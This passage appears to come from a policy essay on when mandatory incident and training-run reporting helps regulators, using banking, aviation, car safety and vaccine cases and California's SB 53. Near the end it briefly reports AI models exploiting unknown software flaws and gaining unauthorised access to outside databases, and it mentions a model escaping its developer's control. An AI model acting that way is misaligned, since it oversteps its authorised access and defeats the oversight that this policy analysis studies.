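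For harms of that size, the main purpose of a report is to let someone intervene before the harm happens. The report therefore has to be about something earlier and smaller, such as a near miss or a failed safety test, for which the authority can set a very low penalty.

### Violations that the firm has not noticed

A firm cannot report a violation it does not know about, and finding out may be expensive. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50% chance that it has broken the rule in the worked example, and checking would cost $2,000. If it doesn't check, it can expect to pay half of $10,000, or $5,000. If it checks and reports what it finds, it can expect to pay the same $5,000 plus the $2,000 cost of checking, or $7,000, so a firm that cares only about money will not check.

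Cutting the reporting penalty to $6,000 would make checking just worthwhile, but would also give firms less reason to prevent violations. A better solution is to keep the reporting penalty at $10,000 and raise the fine for violations that inspectors find to $70,000. Not checking would then cost $7,000 on average, the same as checking.

Fining firms for violations they disclose can discourage them from checking for violations. The Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. After the company disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines, although officials would never have known about the violations otherwise.

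In December 1995 the EPA adopted an Audit Policy that lowers punitive fines for firms that find, promptly disclose and correct their own violations. Disclosure is voluntary, so the policy shows how firms behave when reporting can lower their fines and they have some fear of inspection, but they face no additional penalty for failing to report.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), the legal scholar Jodi Short and the management scholar Michael Toffel tested whether that fear matters by combining data on disclosures under the Audit Policy with enforcement records. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, and if the government had offered them immunity for what they disclosed. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory well, since recent enforcement presumably makes a firm think p is high.

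In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had disclosed violations, and that these facilities went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. The regulators' trust therefore seems to have been justified. But the firms chose whether to disclose, and those that did may have been planning to improve anyway.

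In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared violations disclosed under the Audit Policy with those found through ordinary EPA enforcement, and concluded that the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. Disclosures were more likely to concern failures to report, possibly because a firm has to correct what it discloses, and correcting a late form is much cheaper than rebuilding a chimney. The policy may well encourage firms to look for violations, but it is weak evidence that they will disclose serious ones.

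### Activities that are lawful

Training a large AI model is generally legal, so a developer that reports a training run is not admitting a violation in return for a lower fine. The law can punish the developer only for failing to report. Harford's *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (1987) models firms that face both a pollution limit and a reporting requirement, each imperfectly enforced. A reporting requirement for training runs is like Harford's model without the pollution limit.

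A developer will report a run if doing so costs no more than p × f, where p is the chance that the authority discovers an unreported run and f is the fine for not reporting it. If preparing a report costs $1 million and the authority would discover 5% of unreported runs, the fine has to be at least $20 million.

Reporting becomes much less attractive to developers if it leads to restrictions. If the authority would respond to a report by delaying the run, costing the developer $30 million, the fine for not reporting has to be at least $620 million to make reporting worthwhile. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% lowers that minimum to $62 million. Fines in AI laws therefore need to be large compared with the cost of everything a report might lead to, including delays. An authority that wants candid reports may have to promise not to use them to restrict ordinary training runs, or get much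 better at finding unreported ones.

Many developers would probably report even if not reporting were more profitable. Heyes notes that studies of reporting typically predict some honest reports even without enforcement, and that a firm may have employees or customers who will not tolerate dishonesty. This seems likely at the best-known AI companies, whose staff often speak publicly about safety. A regulator would have less reason to count on honest reporting from a company it had never heard of.

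## What reporting systems in other industries show

Economic theory can predict when firms will report, but not how much their reports help a regulator that already has auditors. Banking is a good test because bank supervisors had wide inspection powers long before some of them began to receive an extra set of reports.

### Reports from banks' accountants

A bank supervisor in the European Union can inspect a bank and order it to change. The outside accounting firm that the bank pays to check its annual accounts may also learn things the supervisor would like to know. Some EU countries now require these accountants to report directly to the supervisor. They may have to send private information, such as a long version of their audit report, or vouch for particular figures, such as how much capital the bank has relative to the risks it takes.

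Balakrishnan, De George and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Reporting to Bank Regulators*, tested whether banks became less risky after countries required auditors to report to bank regulators. The detailed figures are in a 2020 working paper, *Economic Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Reporting to Bank Supervisors*, and the published ones may differ slightly. The researchers surveyed the European Central Bank and the regulators of all 28 countries then in the EU, and checked the answers against national laws. Of the thirteen countries with the duty, Austria, Germany, Portugal and Slovakia had introduced it before 2009, and the other nine introduced it between 2011 and 2016.

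Balakrishnan and colleagues compared how banks changed in countries that introduced the duty with how other banks changed over the same years. Looking only at the first group before and after the duty would have been misleading, because many European banks were recovering from a crisis anyway. For example, if bad loans fell from 8% to 5% of all loans at the first group and from 8% to 7% at the second, they would attribute a fall of 2 percentage points to the duty. The full sample covers 3,161 banks from 2009 to 2018, and the researchers adjusted for differences such as bank size, national economic growth and which version of the international capital rules each bank followed.

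Risk fell on all three measures. Counterparty risk, which is what a bank stands to lose if the other side of a contract fails to pay, fell by about 6.6%. Nonperforming loans, which are usually at least 90 days overdue, fell by 2.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.8% of all loans. The annual price of insuring against a bank's default fell by 0.41 percentage points from an average of 1.63, although this price was available for few banks.

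The fall in bad loans, a third of the average, is suspiciously large, and it is no longer statistically significant if either Hungary or Slovenia is left out. Slovenia had rescued its banks at the end of 2013 and moved many of their bad loans to a state-owned company, which would have lowered the figure even without reports from accountants. The result for counterparty risk is more robust, because it holds when any one of the nine countries is left out.

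Other reforms could also explain the fall in risk, since a country that tightens one banking rule may well be tightening others. Six of the nine laws took effect between 2013 and 2015, around the time the European Central Bank took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks. Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for other reforms that accompanied the duty in every country and found none. They also point out that risk fell most at medium-sized banks, whereas the European Central Bank concentrated on the largest.

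Their best answer to this objection comes from the United Kingdom, where the duty applied only to banks with more than £50 billion in assets. They compared these banks with those holding between £20 billion and £50 billion. Counterparty risk and the price of default insurance fell at the larger banks relative to the smaller ones, but bad loans did not fall significantly. A national reform that affected all British banks equally could not explain these differences. However, few British banks are large enough to fall under the duty, and the data end two years after it began.

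Supervisors carried out fewer on-site examinations after the duty took effect. Some told the researchers that the accountants' reports let them do more work from their own offices and choose better what to examine on site. Counterparty risk fell more in countries where the supervisor had fewer staff per bank, as one would expect if reports are most useful to regulators that can't inspect banks often enough.

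The duty was expensive. Over the next three years, annual loan growth was 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 5.4%. The return on shareholders' money was about one percentage point lower, compared with an average of 3.4%. Accountants' fees rose by about 30%, which suggests that the accountants also did more checking. Some of the fall in risk may therefore have come from closer audits rather than from the information sent to the supervisor.

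A fall in risk is not always good, since a bank can make itself safer by refusing loans to sound businesses. Amel-Zadeh and Barth (2021), in *Auditor Reporting to Bank Regulators*, argue that effective regulation should reduce risk at the riskier banks, and that a fall at banks that were already safe suggests overreach. They think the evidence points more towards overreach. The study does not follow the banks long enough to show whether fewer failed.

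### What happened when some American banks stopped reporting

Until March 2006, the US Federal Reserve required companies that own banks to file detailed financial statements every quarter if they had more than $150 million in assets. It then raised the threshold to $500 million, which let about 1,300 private companies and 91 listed ones file a much shorter form, but it kept its power to inspect them.

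*The Value of Regulators as Monitors* compares the listed companies just below the new threshold with those just above it. Companies could not shrink to qualify for the exemption, because it depended on their assets in June 2005 and the Federal Reserve first announced its plan that November. The exempt companies' share value fell about 7% relative to their book value (assets minus debts, according to their accounts), or roughly $4 million for the average company.

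Investors apparently valued the supervisor's review of the figures. Exempt companies increased their spending on internal controls by 25%. They also later set aside less money for loan losses than their circumstances would predict, which makes profits look better. The supervisor had used the quarterly statements to compare companies and spot outliers, and the prospect of that scrutiny seems to have kept companies' accounts more honest.

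The change brought other exemptions, including simpler supervisory ratings, so fewer reports do not account for all of the lost value. Share prices are also a poor measure of the risk a bank poses to everyone else. But the result weakens the assumption that reporting only burdens firms. It is consistent with the European finding on profits, because a bank can earn a little less and still be worth more to shareholders who trust its accounts.

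### Millions of suspicious activity reports

US banks, casinos, securities firms and money transmitters must tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. The mortgage fraud reports that accumulated before 2008 were part of this system.

Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, or 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). They also filed 20.5 million reports of large cash transactions, which the law requires whether or not anything looks suspicious. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* puts the number of suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025 at 4.8 million. For calendar year 2025, Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in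 2025* (2026) gives a lower count of 4.1 million, up 8% from the year before.

Officials usually defend the system by counting cases. About 15.4% of the FBI's active investigations in fiscal year 2023 had a direct link to suspicious activity or cash reports, according to RegReport's *In 23 annual review FinCEN shows how money laundering reports linked to 15% of crime investigations* (2024). Bramwell (2026), in *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*, reports that criminal investigators at the IRS searched the filings in 94% of their cases in fiscal year 2025. These figures show that investigators find the database worth searching, but not what share of the reports is useful. A few good reports could help in many cases while millions of others sit unread, and the IRS figure also counts searches that find nothing.

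Banks prefer to judge the usefulness of reporting by counting the reports that lead to follow-up. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). They had filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports in a year, and at the median bank only 4% led to any follow-up from law enforcement. That figure probably understates how much the reports are used, since an investigator can read one without contacting the bank that sent it. FinCEN (2026) also uses the filings to publish analyses of trends in financial crime, which don't depend much on any single report.

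Even a 4% follow-up rate would not be obviously bad. If it held for all 4.8 million reports, 192,000 a year would lead to some follow-up. A low rate matters if reports are expensive to write, or if there are so many useless ones that investigators overlook the useful ones.

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts explained how a regulator can cause this by punishing failures to report too harshly. He models a bank that monitors its customers' transactions and knows more about them than the government does, but is rarely certain that one is criminal. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

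Suppose a report costs $200 to prepare, the government has a 5% chance of later discovering a crime the bank did not report, and the fine is $100,000. Failing to report a transfer that is certainly criminal then costs the bank $5,000 on average. The bank therefore saves money by reporting any transfer with more than a 4% chance of being criminal ($200 ÷ $5,000), and the government gets a short list of transfers worth investigating.

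Now suppose the government raises the fine to $10 million. The bank should then report any transfer with at least a 0.04% chance of being criminal, or 1 in 2,500. If 1 in every 1,000 transfers is criminal, even a transfer that nobody at the bank has looked at is well above that threshold. Unless a closer look would clear many transfers, the bank may as well report all of them. The government then learns nothing from the reports, because 1 in 1,000 of the reported transfers is criminal, which it would have guessed without them. The bank also has no reason to keep watching its customers.

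Takáts suggests lower fines, or a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $4,800 would raise the cost of a report to $5,000, and the bank would again report only transfers with at least a 1% chance of being criminal. He notes that US banks filed more reports as fines rose, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This pattern fits the model, although prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

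FinCEN now seems to accept part of the criticism. In April 2026 it proposed a rule that would judge banks' anti-money-laundering programmes more by their effectiveness and less by whether they followed every procedure. Its director told Congress in July that the bureau wanted to cut low-value reporting, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance*.

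Heavy fines are less likely to cause unnecessary reporting when the duty to report depends on something the firm can count. An AI developer knows roughly how much computation a training run has used, so it has little reason to report a run far below the threshold just to be safe. It may have plenty of reason to report that run if the law requires it to report anything that might be a sign of danger.

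### The General Motors ignition switch

The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had both reports and audit powers and still missed a deadly defect in some small General Motors (GM) cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt. The ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM began to recall the cars in February 2014, about a decade after its engineers first learned of the problem. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

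Congress created an early-warning system in 2000, after a series of fatal crashes involving Firestone tyres. Manufacturers have to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regular reports on claims of death and injury, along with counts of complaints and warranty repairs. NHTSA can also demand a manufacturer's records and open an investigation. Its staff considered investigating airbag failures in the GM cars in 2007 and looked at them again in 2010, but NHTSA did not open an investigation either time.

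*Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, examined what had gone wrong. Part of the problem was the reporting form, which had about two dozen broad categories for a car that may have more than 15,000 parts. None of the categories was specific to ignition switches. One manufacturer might file a stalled engine under the engine and another under the electrical system, and a crash in which the airbags did not deploy could go under airbags.

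NHTSA did not check that the manufacturers' reports were complete and accurate, even though it could have inspected their records. The inspector general also found that NHTSA did not follow standard statistical practice when it analysed the reports, so it could not reliably tell a trend from chance. Drivers' complaints might have made up for this, but a single employee did the first screening of about 330 complaints a day.

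GM had sent NHTSA a Wisconsin state trooper's report that identified the ignition switch as a possible reason the airbags had not opened in a fatal crash. NHTSA staff reviewed it but did not follow up. They did not understand the airbags well enough to see why the position of the switch would matter, so they treated the stalling engines and the unopened airbags as separate problems.

GM deserves much of the blame, because it failed to report a known safety defect within five working days, as the law required. In May 2014 it paid a $35 million penalty, which was the most NHTSA could impose at the time and about two hours of the company's revenue. A fine that small gives a firm little reason to report a defect that would be expensive to fix.

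NHTSA might have found the defect sooner with better statistics, or with a competent inspector who had access to GM's engineering files, where staff had discussed the switch for years. The early-warning reports could only suggest where to look for a defect and were never meant to explain one. They were of little use to an office that rarely followed them up with its own inspections.

### Whether the recipient can punish

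*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established systems, so their comparison is better evidence of how such systems differ than of how often they succeed. It does not weigh the systems' benefits against their costs.

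Reporting systems differ in whether the office that receives a report can punish the firm or person who sent it. Wei and Heim find that reports required by law usually go to regulators, who often use them to hold someone responsible. Agencies that cannot punish tend to run voluntary systems, whose purpose is to learn how accidents happen. It is hard to serve both purposes in one system, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes.

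Aviation has separate systems for the two purposes, partly because of a crash in December 1974. An airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the air traffic controller's clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines.

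The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could already inspect airlines and punish pilots, so pilots were reluctant to tell it about their mistakes. It therefore had the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect their reports. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes the names, looks for hazards and sends out warnings. The FAA cannot use the report against the pilot unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns about an unintentional violation another way, it will generally not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot reported it within ten days.

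In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the penalty for a reported violation is zero, and reporting also protects the pilot from the penalty for being caught. Pilots therefore gain from reporting even if the chance of being caught is small. The system has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim also note that it has revealed hazards that other sources missed, and that the FAA involved pilots and airlines early in its design.

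Two million reports are evidence that people trust the system, but they don't show how many crashes it has prevented. Flying has also become much safer for other reasons, including better aircraft and training. The reports are a bad way to measure how common a hazard is, because a sudden increase might mean only that more pilots are reporting.

### Where the duty to report should start

The law requires airlines to report serious accidents. Wei and Heim find that mandatory reporting in other industries also generally applies to death, serious injury or similar harm. Hospitals, for example, must report severe incidents to state agencies. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers' mandatory reports make up about 90% of the reports in the FDA's main database of harmful events.

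This division makes sense because crashes are easier to discover than near misses. A crashed aircraft is hard to hide, so the authorities can easily punish an airline that does not report one. Two pilots may be the only people who know about a near miss, so a duty to report it would be nearly impossible to enforce.

Near misses are much more common than events that cause harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. A system that accepted only reports of major harm would have missed more than 99% of these incidents. Another estimate suggests that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

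Wherever the threshold lies, firms will look for ways to stay below it. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited NHTSA's vague requirements about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over. The manufacturers gave confusing answers and denied that the faults were related to safety. One later recalled its cars for the faults NHTSA had identified.

The best figures on reporting thresholds come from Kesari's 2023 study of data breaches, which Wei and Heim summarise. US states that required firms to report breaches to the state attorney general had 10.1% fewer complaints of identity theft on average, possibly because firms took more care to prevent breaches. Attorneys general can punish firms, so reporting to a body with that power can help if the aim is to deter carelessness. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and firms there did not report breaches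 even when the thief had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Having more reporting channels can help if someone combines the information. By one estimate, 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add detail to another 7% that others have sent. In cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. Wei and Heim warn that this makes the data difficult to combine.

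### Conditions that recur

Reports seem to have helped most where the recipient had too few inspectors to inspect everything but enough capable staff to read the reports. European bank supervisors used accountants' reports to decide what to examine. NHTSA could have used its reports the same way but did little with them. I would give this condition the most weight because the bank evidence is the only evidence here that compares similar firms with and without the reports.

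Reporting systems also worked better when someone other than the firm could catch an omission. Outside accountants report on European banks, though the banks pay them, and several groups of people may report the same bird strike. A clear trigger, such as a stolen file or a crashed aircraft, makes omissions easier to prove and gives firms less reason to report everything just in case. Where only the person reporting knows what happened, as with most near misses, the systems that worked made reporting safer for that person than staying silent.

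These conditions do not guarantee success. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system, including having NASA collect confidential reports of near misses. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the system did not work. The system can do little with a railway worker's report if the employer has not joined. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would be similarly reluctant, since they compete fiercely and already keep much about their models secret.

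## When reports matter because they change the rules

An authority can use a report to enforce an existing rule or to decide whether the rule should change. Suppose an AI company in California reports a dangerous incident, and the report shows that the company ignored its own published safety framework. State law requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Now suppose several companies that followed their frameworks report similar incidents. The Attorney General has no case, but the Legislature may want stricter rules.

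*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, makes much the same distinction. Information about what developers do helps a government design policy, for example by showing whether their safety practices already keep risk acceptably low. It also helps the government direct its few enforcement staff to the right companies.

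Audit access may serve enforcement as well as reports do, or better. It is less useful for changing rules, because the people who change them often can't audit anyone. Legislators do not inspect companies, and an expert committee that sets a standard may have no legal powers. Inspectors' reports on violations would not help legislators or committees much, because companies that followed their frameworks have not committed any violations.

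The case for reports as a way to change rules has four premises:

1. The report reaches people who make rules.
2. It could change their minds.
3. They have the authority to act.
4. They act in time.

If any of these premises is false, even an accurate report changes nothing. The Office of Thrift Supervision knew about AIG's swaps, but the information never reached the people responsible for the wider economy. The Treasury received plenty of reports about mortgage fraud before the 2008 financial crisis, and officials did little with them. The premises would also hold for audit findings if a regulator passed them on promptly and in a form legislators could use. A reporting duty adds to audit powers where regulators don't do this.

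### What a report is worth

Economists measure the value of information by how much it improves a decision. Suppose a new practice, such as letting an AI model run experiments without supervision, has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will cause a loss of 100. A rule against the practice would prevent that loss, but would itself cause a loss of 20 whether or not the practice is dangerous.

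Without more information, the authority should not make the rule, because it would spend 20 to avoid an average loss of 10. A perfect report would let it make the rule only when the practice is dangerous. That would save 80 (the loss of 100 minus the cost of 20) in 10% of cases, so the report is worth 8 on average.

Real reports are less reliable. Suppose this one gives a warning in 80% of dangerous cases and a false alarm in 5% of safe ones. The correct warnings are worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 80, or 6.4. The false alarms lead to unnecessary rules, which reduce this value by 0.9 × 0.05 × 20, or 0.9, to 5.5.

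If the authority never acts on the warnings, the report is worth nothing, and the time spent writing and reading it is wasted. If the authority acts on half of them, the report is worth 2.75. Acting on all of them would then add another 2.75, while making the report perfect would add only 1.25. Lawmakers who design a reporting duty may therefore do better to focus on who will act on the reports than to keep improving the form.

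Too many false alarms also make a report worthless. If 40% of safe practices trigger a warning, a warning raises the chance of danger only from 10% to about 18%. The rule is justified only if that chance is at least 20%, so the authority should ignore the warning.

A report is most valuable to an undecided authority. If the practice had a 20% chance of being dangerous, the rule would on average cost as much as it saved, and a perfect report would be worth 16. At 1%, the report would be worth 0.8, because the authority would almost always be right to do nothing. At 90%, the authority should make the rule even without a report, and the report would be worth only 2.

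Audits reduce the value of a report only if the inspectors share their findings with the rule makers. If the rule makers already have audit findings that are right as often as the imperfect report, even a perfect report adds only 2.5, the difference between 8 and 5.5.

### The rotavirus vaccine of 1999

In August 1998 the US government licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a group of experts that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), recommended it for healthy infants. This recommendation was an official standard for doctors, so the committee changed a rule when it later withdrew the recommendation.

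In trials before the rotavirus vaccine was licensed, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 other infants. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the difference was not statistically significant, but the committee asked for monitoring after the vaccine went on sale. CDC and the FDA run a national database of harmful events after vaccination. Manufacturers had to report any such event they heard about, while doctors could choose whether to report.

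According to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*, the database received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield between 18 December 1998 and 2 June 1999. It had received four for all other vaccines combined in the previous eight years. CDC started two studies and alerted the committee on 17 June. By early July there were 15 reports, and on 16 July CDC recommended that doctors stop giving the vaccine until at least November. The manufacturer, Wyeth, stopped distributing it at about the same time.

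Wyeth withdrew the vaccine from the market in October, two weeks before the committee acted, according to *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. The committee withdrew its recommendation on 22 October, as CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* records. That was less than five months after the database had its first ten reports.

Fifteen reports did not prove that the vaccine was dangerous. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. Only 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week. But CDC knew that doctors fail to report many cases, so the true number was probably higher. The illnesses also clustered suspiciously soon after the first dose.

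The studies confirmed that the vaccine raised the risk of intussusception. One compared 429 infants who had had the condition with 1,763 who had not, and found that the risk was 37 times higher three to seven days after a first dose. CDC estimated that the vaccine caused one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. CDC had started the studies because of the reports, and had paused vaccination while it waited for the results.

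Audit access to Wyeth would probably not have helped. An inspector could have confirmed that the factory made the vaccine correctly, but the evidence was in hospitals in seven states. The timing of the reports also helped, because a pause in July did little harm when rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

The case is weaker evidence for compulsory reporting than for reporting in general, since doctors and parents could report voluntarily and may well have supplied most of the cases. The danger was easy to detect because about one infant in 10,000 developed a distinctive illness within days of the vaccine. CDC contrasts this with an older polio vaccine that caused paralysis about once in a million doses. Harm from an AI model could be harder to recognise than either, for example if it looked like an ordinary cyberattack.

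### How AI laws provide for their own revision

California's AI law requires state officials to tell legislators about the reports they receive. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, companies report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. The Attorney General must send them a similar summary of warnings from the companies' employees. The office and the Attorney General can also pass on individual reports without waiting for the yearly summary.

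The state's Department of Technology must also advise the Legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The definition of a frontier model includes the compute threshold, now 10^26 operations. The department must consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law would apply to it, and whether an outsider could check. An analysis by the California Assembly describes the department's role as offering guidance, so the Legislature would have to pass an amendment to change either definition.

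Legislators may not learn much from anonymous summaries. Few companies are at the frontier, and the office has to leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. A statement that three unnamed companies had four incidents would give legislators little idea of which rule to change. A legislator who wanted to know more would have to persuade the office to pass on the reports themselves.

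The law does not expressly allow the office to send the Legislature the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and the yearly summary covers only incidents. The office must also restrict the quarterly summaries to staff who specifically need to see them. There are good security reasons for this, but information about the least visible use of AI may never reach the people who could change the rules about it.

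The European Union has a shorter route from reports to new rules. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and developers of such models have extra duties. The European Commission can change that threshold itself, and add other indicators of risk, to keep up with technology. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission also receives developers' reports under the Act, so it does not have to wait for another office to pass them on.

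The Commission's power works well for updating a number that goes out of date. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers also be able to replace the measure itself, because training compute may stop being a good guide to which models matter. A legislature can do this too, if it is willing to return to the subject. Bommasani and colleagues cite California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

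### The evidence dilemma

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a long guide to carrying out SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, but if it waits to learn more, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

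They argue that SB 53 eases the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices. It also trusts them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and government bodies then check the companies' claims. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had already called the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

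Whether this works depends on how fast the evidence arrives compared with the harm. In the earlier example, suppose that 30 of the 100 is lost while the authority waits for a perfect report. The rule can then prevent a loss of only 70, and the report is worth 5 instead of 8. If 80 is lost during the wait, the report is worth nothing, because the rule would cost as much as the 20 it could still prevent.

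A government can therefore safely wait for evidence about a danger that grows slowly or does limited damage at first, but not about one whose first clear sign is a catastrophe. Reports of near misses and failed tests help with the second kind of danger only if such signs come early enough. The Carnegie guide partly recognises this problem. It calls SB 53 a first step and says California will need better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

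Several of the people who wrote the guide, including its lead writer, Scott Singer, also worked on the report to Newsom that first set out "trust but verify", and one of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. They know the law unusually well, but they are defending an approach they helped to create.

### Reporting instead of regulating

A legislature can pass a reporting law to appear active. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the charge of "transparency washing", or pursuing disclosure in place of real change. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied, and that safety and liability provisions were traded away. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy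 group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

This is a good objection if the legislature would otherwise have passed something stronger. Suppose the practice in the example had a 30% chance of being dangerous. A rule made at once would cost 20 and prevent an expected loss of 30, saving 10 on average. The imperfect report would be worth 18.5 compared with doing nothing if the authority always acted on it, but only 9.25 if it acted half the time. A legislature that expects to ignore half the warnings should make the rule now.

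In California, the alternative to a reporting law may have been no law, since Newsom had vetoed a more demanding AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. A reporting law is better than none as long as someone sometimes acts on the reports. It would be harder to defend if Congress adopted it as a national standard and barred states from going further, which is what worries ARI.

Bommasani and colleagues sensibly suggest deciding beforehand how officials will analyse the information and use it to make decisions. A law could go further and require the government to say publicly, within a fixed time, whether it will change a rule in response to a serious warning. SB 53 requires annual recommendations about definitions but does not require the Legislature to respond to them.

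### A first step towards heavier regulation

Other critics worry that governments will do too much with reports. In October 2024, the US government was proposing to make AI companies report large training runs, under an order that the next administration revoked. The law firm Freshfields, advising companies in *US Signals Expanded AI Export Regulations in Forthcoming Reporting Requirements* (2024), predicted that the reports themselves would have little effect on established developers. It was more concerned that they could become the basis for further regulation, including export controls.

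Reporting laws make later regulation easier. Once a statute defines "frontier developer" and officials know which companies qualify, legislators can add a new duty with a short amendment. Officials also gain experience of the industry and a reason to ask for more powers. This is largely why some people who fear a catastrophe from AI support reporting laws, and why some who think AI regulation will stifle a useful technology oppose them even when the reports are easy to write.

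California's recent history fits both the hope and the fear. In September 2026, a year after signing SB 53, Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). In November he announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The yearly summaries under SB 53 were not yet due, so they cannot have been the reason. Newsom may have been responding to publicly reported events, and California might have taken these steps without SB 53.

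The objection is strongest against an authority that would regulate regardless of what the reports showed. In the original example, always making the rule costs 20 and saves 10 on average, so a reporting system that always led to a rule would do more harm than good. But an authority that considers the reports will sometimes learn that a rule is unnecessary. Governments also loosen rules, as the Federal Reserve did for smaller bank companies in 2006.

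People who argue about reporting may therefore be disagreeing about the rules that would follow. Someone who thinks governments usually regulate AI badly has a reason to oppose even a cheap reporting duty. A time limit on the duty could reassure these critics a little, because legislators would have to vote to renew it. But if the vote came at a bad time, the duty could lapse and leave the government with less information.

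Companies may also report less candidly if they fear that their reports will lead to new rules. Promising not to punish them for what they report doesn't solve this, because they will still have to obey those rules.

### Rules that arrive too late

Even a legislature that reads the reports carefully may not keep up with AI. Suppose a company reports an incident in California in February 2027. The incident would first appear in the yearly summary due in January 2028. If the Legislature passed an amendment in autumn 2028 and it took effect in January 2029, almost two years after the report, the model involved could already be obsolete.

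Ziosi and colleagues write that in the year after SB 53 became law, AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Calls to amend the law followed before the state had published any yearly summary.

The Office of Emergency Services can shorten the delay by passing on an urgent report immediately. Rule makers can also act faster if they don't need a new statute. The CDC went from ten reports to recommending against RotaShield in 44 days because it already had the authority to advise doctors. Bommasani and colleagues point out that regulators could likewise use their existing powers against some of the dangers that AI incident reports reveal. This would work better for a medical chatbot, which already has a regulator, than for a model that escapes its developer's control.

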